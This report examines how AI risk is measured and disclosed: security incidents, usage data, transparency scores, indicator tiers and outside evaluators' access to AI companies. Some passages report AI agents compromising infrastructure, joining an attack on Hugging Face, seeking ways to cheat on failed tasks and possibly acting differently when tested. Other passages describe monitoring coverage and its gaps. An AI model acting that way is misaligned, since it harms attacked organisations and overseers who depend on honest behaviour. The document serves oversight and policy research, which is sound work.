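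OpenAI also provides evidence that the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. After the incident, it measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. A ranking of models cannot show this difference, because it comes entirely from how the company runs them.

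OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Even a leaderboard for this test would have counted these tasks as ordinary failures, without showing that the agents had responded to failure by looking for ways to cheat.

Benchmarks therefore gave advance evidence of what escaped agents could do, but trackers had no comparable evidence on how likely an escape was. It would have helped to know what share of agent activity a company monitors, broken down by type of work, and how long it takes to respond to the first sign of trouble. For OpenAI's cyber evaluations, the share covered by its main monitoring software would have been zero, which the company could have calculated easily. A sealed test of whether oversight catches sabotage, as Chan and colleagues propose, would be more informative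 but would take much more work.

### How far outsiders could check the July incident

The two published investigations only partly fill this gap. METR sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were so long that much of the analysis had to be left to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay for the work, though METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it values at roughly $400,000.

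OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers how the agents behaved and why they joined the attack. It explicitly excludes the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, all of which a measurement of security would have to include. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped to validate its account, but METR neither checked that account nor saw it before publication.

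METR also says it knew that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, it says, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can still learn a great deal from the report, but needing an invitation weakens an investigator's position.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) adds that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's own account, which included code and evidence from its systems.

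### The case for secrecy, and what companies could release

Companies have good reasons to keep some security data private. Attackers could use a table of security ratings to choose which company to attack first, and a list of unmonitored systems to choose where to break in. The risk may be growing, since OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face. Someone with such a model could exploit a published weakness before the company fixed it. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had breached.

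But some of the secrecy is meant to protect trade secrets rather than to keep information from attackers. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures, and METR gives intellectual property as the reason. A company may be entitled to that protection. The security argument for secrecy also weakens once a company has repaired a fault. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed accounts within about six weeks of the attack.

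A company that still has security faults could release a grade without the details behind it. If an auditor rated the company at RAND's level 3, a government would learn that criminal gangs would probably fail to steal the company's weights and that a leading state might succeed. An attacker would learn roughly the same, but not which of the 38 attack routes to try. A very low grade could still attract thieves, so the auditor might give the company time to improve before publishing the grade.

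METR took another approach in its assessment of the four companies. Each company received a private report, as Backlist describes, and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report. A company could use this arrangement to hide embarrassing as well as dangerous evidence. METR partly addresses this by stating whether it had to leave out anything important to its conclusions, so readers know when to be suspicious.

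Aggregated figures can protect a company by keeping details from attackers, but they can also hide gaps from regulators. Suppose a company monitors all of its agents' activity except cyber evaluations, which make up 3 per cent. If it announces that it monitors 97 per cent, an attacker learns little, but a regulator would probably be reassured and miss a gap like the one at OpenAI. The company could instead publish its lowest coverage for any type of work without naming the type. That figure would be zero, so the regulator would know to ask questions, but an attacker would still have to search for the gap.

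## Usage data: what developers and surveys record and what is published

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers receives every message people send to the model, so it can record in detail what they ask for. It doesn't have to search for this information, whereas Anthropic learned how often its agents had broken into real systems only when it went looking. Critics who call usage "unmeasured" are therefore mostly wrong about developers, although little of what developers record appears in trackers.

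Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, give four reasons why developers publish so little usage data. Users share personal and business secrets with AI systems. People hired to read the conversations would face repetitive and sometimes distressing work. Millions of messages arrive each day, far more than any team could read. Published results could also show competitors who a company's customers are. Anthropic built Clio, the system the paper describes, to get around the first three problems. The fourth remains, because better software doesn't make the results less revealing to competitors.

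### How Anthropic turns conversations into categories

Clio uses language models to do the reading, in six steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private details. Simple facts, such as the number of turns, need no model.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups of near neighbours.
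3. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group that could still identify someone.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from "Writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.

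A request for help writing to a landlord about damp might end up in a group called "Draft complaints about housing repairs". Anthropic counts information as private even if it identifies only a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Real conversations probably change topic more than invented ones, so accuracy may be lower in practice. In a separate privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information.

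Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, or about $490 per million. That excludes the wages of the people who built Clio, but once a company has such a system, the cost of collecting usage figures does little to explain why they are missing.

Clio can also reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, because its groups come from what people ask, whereas benchmark designers have to decide in advance what to test. In a sample of one million conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10 per cent. Smaller groups included dream interpretation and running fantasy role-playing games. Anthropic also found a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that could not be seen in any single conversation.

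### What the published studies found

Anthropic uses this kind of analysis for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, especially at work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that in the first edition, from February 2025, people worked with Claude in 57 per cent of cases and handed the task over in 43 per cent. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37.2 per cent of requests, which could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. In the January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks. The ten most common made up 24 per cent of conversations.

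Earlier editions each used about a week of data. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day, so the categories can be checked against outside events. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A classifier that assigned topics badly would be unlikely to produce such a spike.

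The June edition also records what Claude produced. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, 17 per cent of conversations ended in an explanation, 15 per cent in a document or report and 11 per cent in guidance. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends.

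Counting conversations is becoming less informative as agents do more of the work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt. Each counts as one conversation, although an agent session can last for hours. Anthropic accepts that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and it now also rates how many decisions users leave to Claude.

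Usage records don't show what people think of the results, so Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to samples of the same people's sessions. Of the respondents, 86 per cent said that AI made them faster, but they weren't typical workers. About 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions. As the software trials showed, people can also be wrong about how much time AI saves them.

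OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard studied ChatGPT in a similar way and released *How People Use ChatGPT* as a working paper in September 2025. According to Harvard Business School's AI Institute, they took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, removed identifying details, and had language models sort the messages into categories. No member of the team saw what users had written. OpenAI gives the total as 1.5 million conversations, perhaps because the paper combines several samples.

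About 80 per cent of ChatGPT use was practical guidance, seeking information or writing, Gizmodo reports. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post on the study's methods, adds that use outside work rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2025. A benchmark-based tracker focused on mathematics and coding would miss most of this activity. But the study covers consumer use, so it can't show that people mainly use ChatGPT outside work. It would exclude, for example, bank staff who all use ChatGPT through a business contract. The first Clio study also left out business customers, but Anthropic has since begun including requests that companies' software sends directly to its models.

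### Use inside the laboratories

For governments worried about AI that speeds up its own development, use inside AI companies matters more than use by the public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this speedup and that the evidence has to come from within the companies. The article includes some evidence from Anthropic. In September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added three measurements that Anthropic plans to publish regularly: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

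Anthropic measured AI's share of its AI research and development on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

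Anthropic's models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might give Claude too much credit. If that bias stayed the same from February to August, it would distort Claude's estimated share more than the rise in that share, but no one outside Anthropic publishes a series that could confirm the share or its rise.

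The share also depends on what counts as work. Suppose researchers do 100 tasks a month themselves. Claude then makes small experiments so easy to run that they add 35 more, all led by Claude. If every task counted equally, Claude would now lead 26 per cent of the work, even though people were doing as much as before.

The oversight figures are closer to the data that trackers lacked before the break-ins of 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked all their actions and blocked one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. These figures show how much Anthropic relies on AI to watch AI, but not how many harmful actions both systems missed. They also cover only one platform,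 which may not include the evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached real targets.

Anthropic was more guarded about computing power. It estimates that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research and development during one week in July, and calls this estimate conservative. Even this partial disclosure is notable, because Chan and colleagues rate the division of computing power as highly sensitive. But a single week's share doesn't show how much Anthropic spends or whether the share is rising. Anthropic also points out that some safety research needs people more than computers.

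An outside check followed in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy is the obvious reason the public didn't see this evidence. The cost of collecting it cannot be the reason, because Anthropic already had it and had shown it to METR. Even full publication might not have settled how much AI was speeding up the research, since researchers at both METR and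 Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

Some internal figures become public because investors want them. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes the company's filing for its stock market launch. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices, passed its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The value of this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. Daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average.

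Compared with METR's estimate, these figures suggest that the volume of AI use greatly overstates its effect. Use rose 250-fold and code 45-fold, while the pace of development only about doubled, though the periods differ. Some of that doubling may be due to extra staff and computing power. Much of the added code may be waiting for review, as the studies of software firms found.

Anthropic's count of working hours has a similar weakness. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' hours first exceeded human hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct worked six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spend about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for a person to respond. If the count includes the waiting, six hours of agent time include about 1.2 hours of activity.

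A better indicator might be how much authority people have handed over to AI. In *Beyond benchmarks* (Mogensen and Stockton), METR's Ajeya Cotra asks what fraction of code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. Anthropic says in its filing that Claude writes over 90 per cent of contributions to its code, but a company could report that figure whether or not people check every line.

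### Scores for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford run, compares how much developers disclose about their large general-purpose models. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays the people who prepare its data. The average score was 37 out of 100. Because the indicators measure disclosure, a developer can score well even if the figures it publishes make it look bad.

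*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the researchers changed the indicators that year, adding some on usage data, monitoring and how developers acquire data. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI mentions the new criteria when it reports the fall. A company that disclosed as much as in 2024 could have lost points, so the 18-point drop is weak evidence that developers became more secretive. Scoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators would show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

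In the 2025 edition, developers tend to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they disclose much less about how people use those models and what effects follow, which are among the most opaque subjects. A tracker that relied on public documents would therefore have the imbalance that critics see in trackers, because it is already present in what developers publish.

On Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the nine American companies outscore the four others on average because they disclose more about usage, impact and accountability after release. Companies that mostly sell to businesses also score considerably higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Clio's low running cost supports that conclusion, at least for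 usage data.

### What outsiders can count

A survey can cover every developer's products without needing the developers' permission. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18 per cent of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. The Bureau previously asked a narrower question, so these figures aren't directly comparable with its older ones. The survey measures what share of firms use AI, but not how much they rely on it. A bakery whose owner asks a chatbot for recipes and an insurer that lets AI agents settle claims would both answer yes.

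API routers are companies that let programmers send requests to many developers' models through a single account, so the routers can count how much text each model handles for their customers. These customers are people who want to switch between models, and the data doesn't include large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Code is easier for outsiders to track because many programmers work in public and some AI tools sign their changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million public changes a week on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, or 4.5 per cent of all public changes there. That implies about 58 million public changes a week. GitHub handles about 275 million changes a week, public and private, so if the figures are from the same period, outsiders can see only about a fifth of them.

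Companies that sell tools for managing programmers have records of private code. One of them, Jellyfish, has data on about 276,000 customers. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's products account for nearly a third of the code changes these customers submit for review, and that spending on AI coding tools has grown tenfold this year to about 2 per cent of development costs. OpenAI's coding agent appeared in the data only when OpenAI released its Astra model. A rise in AI use in such data can therefore partly reflect the addition of products that the data did not previously cover.

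The table shows what these sources can reveal about four things that a government might want to know.

| Source | Severe misuse | What agents do | Use inside AI companies | Use of rival products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index | No | Partly | No | No |
| ChatGPT study | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's internal figures | No | Partly | Yes, for one company | No |
| Census survey | No | No | No | Yes, combined |
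| Router data | No | No | No | Partly |
| GitHub and Jellyfish | No | Code only | No | Partly |

None of these sources covers severe misuse, and Clio's privacy rules are one reason. If one person used Claude to plan an attack, Clio would leave the conversation out of its summaries because its group would be too small. A larger group of harmful conversations would show how common a request was, but not whether anybody acted on the answers.

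Developers look separately for people who misuse their models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a 154-page report on cases that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and hacking to weapons development. The cases show that serious misuse happens, but a count of them, like a count of security incidents, would depend on how hard the company looks. It would also miss anyone who had switched to a model run on their own computer, where no developer sees the conversation.

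### Objections to publishing more

Privacy is a serious objection because Clio offers no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explain that they rely on several imperfect barriers and on tests because formal protections are hard to apply to written summaries. *CLIOPATRA* is about ways to extract private information from such systems. The risk is greatest when a company publishes thousands of detailed descriptions. It is much smaller for broad totals, such as the share of conversations about tax, and hardly arises for the number of agents a company runs internally. Privacy can justify withholding some details, but it doesn't explain why most developers publish no regular totals.

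Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding internal figures. Details of how a company has sped up its research could help rivals do the same, which neither its shareholders nor people who want AI development to slow down would want. One proposal is for companies to give their figures to a third party that publishes only an industry total. Cotra doubts that this would hide much, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess whose figures were whose. She also doubts that reporting confidentially to a government agency would be enough, because nobody yet knows which indicators matter most and working that out takes open scientific debate.

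The trade-secrets argument is weaker when a company publishes similar facts to impress investors. In its filing, Anthropic presents its growing use of Claude as a way to strengthen its lead. Incentives don't explain everything it has released, since the misuse report and a safety share of only 6 per cent do little to promote the company. But Toner and colleagues describe public evidence on AI's role in AI research as almost entirely dependent on voluntary releases, which a company can stop when the figures are unfavourable.

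Companies are hard to compare because they use different categories. Coding dominates Anthropic's reports and is a small part of OpenAI's study, but the two companies also have different users. Running the same software on both sets of conversations would separate the effects of users and categories. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar by applying Clio to two public collections of chats with other models. Coding made up 15 to 25 per cent of conversations in every collection, while other uses varied widely. One collection had a great many requests for help with image-generator prompts, and the other had many attempts to test a model's limits. These differences came from the users, since the method was the same. Using shared categories would require little more than another run from each company, although the companies would have to agree on the categories first.

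Some people argue that usage lags behind capability, so it can't give early warning. A model may be able to help with an attack months before anyone tries, and a developer can restrict its most capable model to a few customers. Anthropic's survey gives some support to the idea of a lag, because respondents said AI could do more of their work than Claude's usage records showed. But they were unusually keen users, which may explain part of the difference. How often people use AI for a task also doesn't show how much the task matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis was the main subject in 33.7 per cent of 207,049 research sessions, although scientists in a survey said that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

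Benchmarks are usually better than public usage data for early warning of dangerous abilities. But use inside AI companies can come before public benchmark scores. Developers usually announce scores when they release a model, and Cotra points out that a company could keep a much better model to itself. If its researchers were already handing most of their work to that model, data on internal usage would show the change before public benchmark scores did.

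Waiting until research is fully automated would be too late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it. An index that showed no work at AL5 would not be reassuring if the share at AL4 and the pace of research were rising together.

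## Remedies that have been tried or proposed, and how well they work

One remedy is to decide what people need to know, then state openly which parts of it nobody can measure yet. The United Nations has tried this for ten years, and it would also suit AI trackers. In 2015, UN members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, on topics from poverty to climate change, and divided them into 169 narrower targets. A body of national statisticians, the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), then had nine months to choose indicators for the targets. Many targets had no data, and some had no agreed method for collecting it.

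### A list that shows its blanks

The group put these indicators on the list anyway and sorted the whole list into three tiers.

- Tier I: the concept is clear, an international method exists, and at least half of the countries in every relevant region, with at least half of its people, regularly produce the data.
- Tier II: the concept is clear and a method exists, but countries don't regularly produce the data.
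- Tier III: no international method exists yet.

The starting counts come from *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), the IAEG-SDGs' review of its own work, and the latest counts come from its *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026). "Mixed" indicators have parts in different tiers.

| Date | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
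| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 |
| Late 2020 | 130 | 97 | 0 | 4 |
| March 2026 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 |

Tier III emptied mainly because people developed the missing methods. According to IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2019), 20 indicators were still in Tier III in December 2019, before any large change to the list, and three of those were nearly ready. So roughly four in five of the original 83 moved up because somebody had worked out how to measure them. The other 17 had stalled or had no agency in charge, and the group proposed to replace, revise or in a few cases delete them, as part of a package of 14 replacements, 8 revisions, 8 additions and 6 deletions. The UN Statistical Commission approved the package in March 2020 (IISD, *UN Statistical Commission Adopts 36 Changes to SDG Indicators*,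 2020). Target 11.c, on helping the poorest countries construct resilient buildings from local materials, lost its only indicator because nobody could suggest a usable replacement.

An indicator that leaves Tier III has a method but may still have no data, so leaving is only a partial success. Tier II grew from 59 to 92 indicators while Tier III shrank. Tier I has nearly doubled since adoption, but some of its newer indicators are replacements that the group accepted only because data already existed. Coverage of trends is still below 30 per cent for the goals on gender equality, cities, climate and peace. The 2026 review attributes this to missing sources, legal obstacles and the sensitivity of some topics, among other causes. Governments and agencies had also expected extra money for measurement, but most of it never came. Some governments had told their members of the group to oppose politically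 awkward indicators.

The tiers also stopped recording new gaps. The rules for the 2020 and 2025 reviews barred any proposal that lacked an established method, so a topic that nobody could yet measure could not be added to the list. The group had a fair reason, since countries had already paid for their reporting systems and every addition meant more work. The case for barring empty rows from an AI tracker is much weaker, because they don't oblige anyone to report anything.

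An AI tracker with the same tiers would put public benchmarks in Tier I. Uplift trials would go in Tier II, because researchers know how to run them but rarely do. Containment would probably go in Tier III, since the sealed sabotage test that Chan and colleagues describe is still a proposal. The tiers would show that something was missing, but not why, so the tracker would need another column for the likely reason. It should also name who is responsible for filling each gap, because the UN indicators without a responsible agency were among those that never got a method.

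### Four benchmarks and a trial

An organisation with a fixed budget may have to give up some benchmarks to measure something its indicator set doesn't cover. Suppose it has 10 units to spend on estimating how useful a model is at work. Each benchmark costs 1 unit and has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. The average of ten benchmarks therefore has an error variance of 0.82.

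A trial with people costs 6 units and has a variance of 2, and its errors are unrelated to those of the benchmarks. If the organisation buys the trial, it can still afford four benchmarks, which have a combined variance of 0.85. Weighting each reading by its precision gives a total variance of

1 / (1/0.85 + 1/2) = 0.60.

Six benchmarks added so little information that the money would be better spent on even a very imprecise trial, with a variance of up to about 23. The trial would still be the better choice if it cost 9 units, which would leave room for only one benchmark and give a total variance of 0.67. At 10 units, it would leave no room for benchmarks, and its variance of 2 would be much worse than that of the ten benchmarks.

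The result depends on correlations that nobody has measured. The two plans would be equally good if the benchmarks' errors had a correlation of one third, and the ten benchmarks would win if the correlation were lower. They would also win, by 0.82 to 0.84, if the trial's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of each benchmark. An organisation that uses its benchmarks to compare models or to catch faulty tests would lose more by giving them up than this calculation shows.

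### Questions that would change somebody's mind

That example assumes everyone wants to estimate the same quantity. Where a tracker covers many risks, its compilers can ask how far each indicator would move people's beliefs about the thing they ultimately care about. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define this value of information as

H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit when a belief is 50 per cent and zero when it is 0 or 100 per cent. The current belief is p, and the chance of a positive result is q. The belief would become p₁ after a positive result and p₀ after a negative one.

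An official might think there is a 20 per cent chance that current models substantially help beginners with dangerous laboratory work. She gives an uplift trial a 25 per cent chance of a positive result, which would raise her estimate to 50 per cent, while a negative result would lower it to 10 per cent. On average, the trial would give her 0.12 bits of information. Another written benchmark is equally likely to come out high or low, but would move her estimate only to 22 or 18 per cent, an average of 0.002 bits. The trial would provide more information for the money spent unless it cost more than about 66 times as much as the benchmark.

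In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their own views if it happened or didn't. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = 0.025). The comparison favours the interviews somewhat, because the website questions weren't meant as indicators of extinction.

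The most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It had 6.3 per cent of the highest possible value, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best question from the websites. But few governments would want to wait for that answer, and the formula does not account for whether an answer arrives early enough to act on. Anyone who uses it to design a tracker should first exclude indicators that come too late.

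People also disagree about what would change their minds. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics of AI risk said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities and to the development of lethal technologies. People who were already worried cared more about research on whether AI pursues the goals its developers intend (alignment). Both groups cared whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. An indicator of that kind deserves priority in a tracker for readers who disagree, even if neither group ranks it first.

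These values all depend on people's predictions of their own reactions. Similar forecasters badly misjudged the results of the laboratory trial, and they may be no better at predicting their own responses to a result. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. They acknowledge that the method is labour-intensive and suggest that language models could do some of the work.

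So far language models are not much good at naming events that will move a forecast. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on real events. For each question, a model had to name another event that would resolve within a set 30-day window and move the market. The researchers then compared the average price in the 24 hours before that event with the average in the 24 hours after it. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. But scores had a correlation of 0.90 with models' general capability, so newer models may do better.

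### Cheap tests as triggers

An organisation that can't afford a trial of every model can use a cheap test to decide which ones to trial. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, one of which would substantially help beginners with dangerous work. A written test costs 1 unit per model and a trial costs 50. The test has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the dangerous model and a 20 per cent chance of flagging each of the others. Testing all the models and running trials only on those flagged costs 255 units on average, compared with 1,000 for a trial of each, but leaves a 10 per cent chance of missing the dangerous model.

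Random checks would barely reduce that risk. If the organisation also ran a trial on one in ten of the models the test had cleared, it would spend another 77 units a year and catch a missed dangerous model about once in a hundred years. A second trigger with different weaknesses would help more. If reports from staff or users caught half of the models the test missed, the risk would fall to 5 per cent. The organisation could also schedule a trial every year regardless of the scores, which would limit how long a miss lasted but wouldn't prevent one.

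A threshold set at human-expert level on the virology test would not be useful, because models already outscore experts and every leading model would trigger it. A jump in score since the last trial would be a better trigger than a fixed score.

Toner and colleagues describe a different problem with benchmarks for AI research. They arrange the work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. Evidence of progress on the top rungs might appear only shortly before AI could do all the work, too late for a warning. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how quickly models move from one lower rung to the next.

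Chan and colleagues suggest combining signals from inside companies. They would be especially concerned if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its research both rose at once. Either increase alone could be harmless, since a company might delegate more because its models had improved, or find more defects because it was looking harder.

There is little evidence on how well triggers work. According to Toner and colleagues, several developers already treat the ability to automate AI research as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the frameworks containing these rules are at an early stage. The Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution, because OpenAI let its tests continue after an early alert. A threshold is of little use unless someone has to take a specific action when it is crossed.

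Some misses come from testing at the wrong time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that models may recognise a test and behave differently, in which case a low score would not set off the trigger. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the incident's published timeline supports its point about timing.

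### Access to what companies already know

Most of the missing security and usage indicators depend on records inside AI companies, so outsiders need either a legal right to see those records or the company's consent. The table compares four arrangements for access.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal | Who sees it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and model tests that the European Commission demands | The Commission | Commission had asked about security practices in August |
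| White House accord | Whatever a company agrees to show its auditor | The auditor, and others if the company agrees | Six companies had signed, with no legal obligation |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Internal tools, incidents and safety practices | METR, then the public after redactions | Six METR researchers had access |
| OpenAI's agreements with assessors | Subjects agreed with each assessor | Four organisations | First phase agreed on 16 November |

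The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine companies that don't comply. But Toner and colleagues warn that the law may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. These include the models most relevant to containment and automated research.

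American states are moving more slowly. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors. A registry would help the public judge a company's auditors but wouldn't reveal their findings.

Workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that leading AI companies had been willing to share information informally. A legal duty could make them more guarded by giving their lawyers more say. This is a real drawback, but informal sharing mostly helps the officials who receive it, and a company can stop sharing at any time. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with sensitive details going to government and general figures to the public.

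Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than the others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators study it and publish their conclusions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

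Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that does narrow reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Some others can publish without permission but see less than METR does.

Even METR's access doesn't guarantee that the public will see much. Anthropic made cuts to the November assessment before the public saw it. The public still learned METR's conclusion and that material was missing, but it couldn't check the reasoning.

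In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic's own figures support him on volume. Its systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and six researchers reading 20 each a day would cover 0.6 per cent of them.

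How much this matters depends on what they are looking for. A random sample of 600 transcripts would almost certainly reveal a problem that affected 1 per cent of all transcripts, but would have less than a 1 per cent chance of revealing one that affected one in 100,000. Some of the most important questions, though, require little reading. Six people with access to staff could soon find out whether a company monitors all its agents, and in OpenAI's case the answer would have exposed the unmonitored cyber evaluations.

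Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which Anthropic already runs a joint business group. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funding. This would remove the payment, but Anthropic could still end their access.

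OpenAI promised something similar in September and has so far delivered less. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, but says the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a weaker standard. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the full version.

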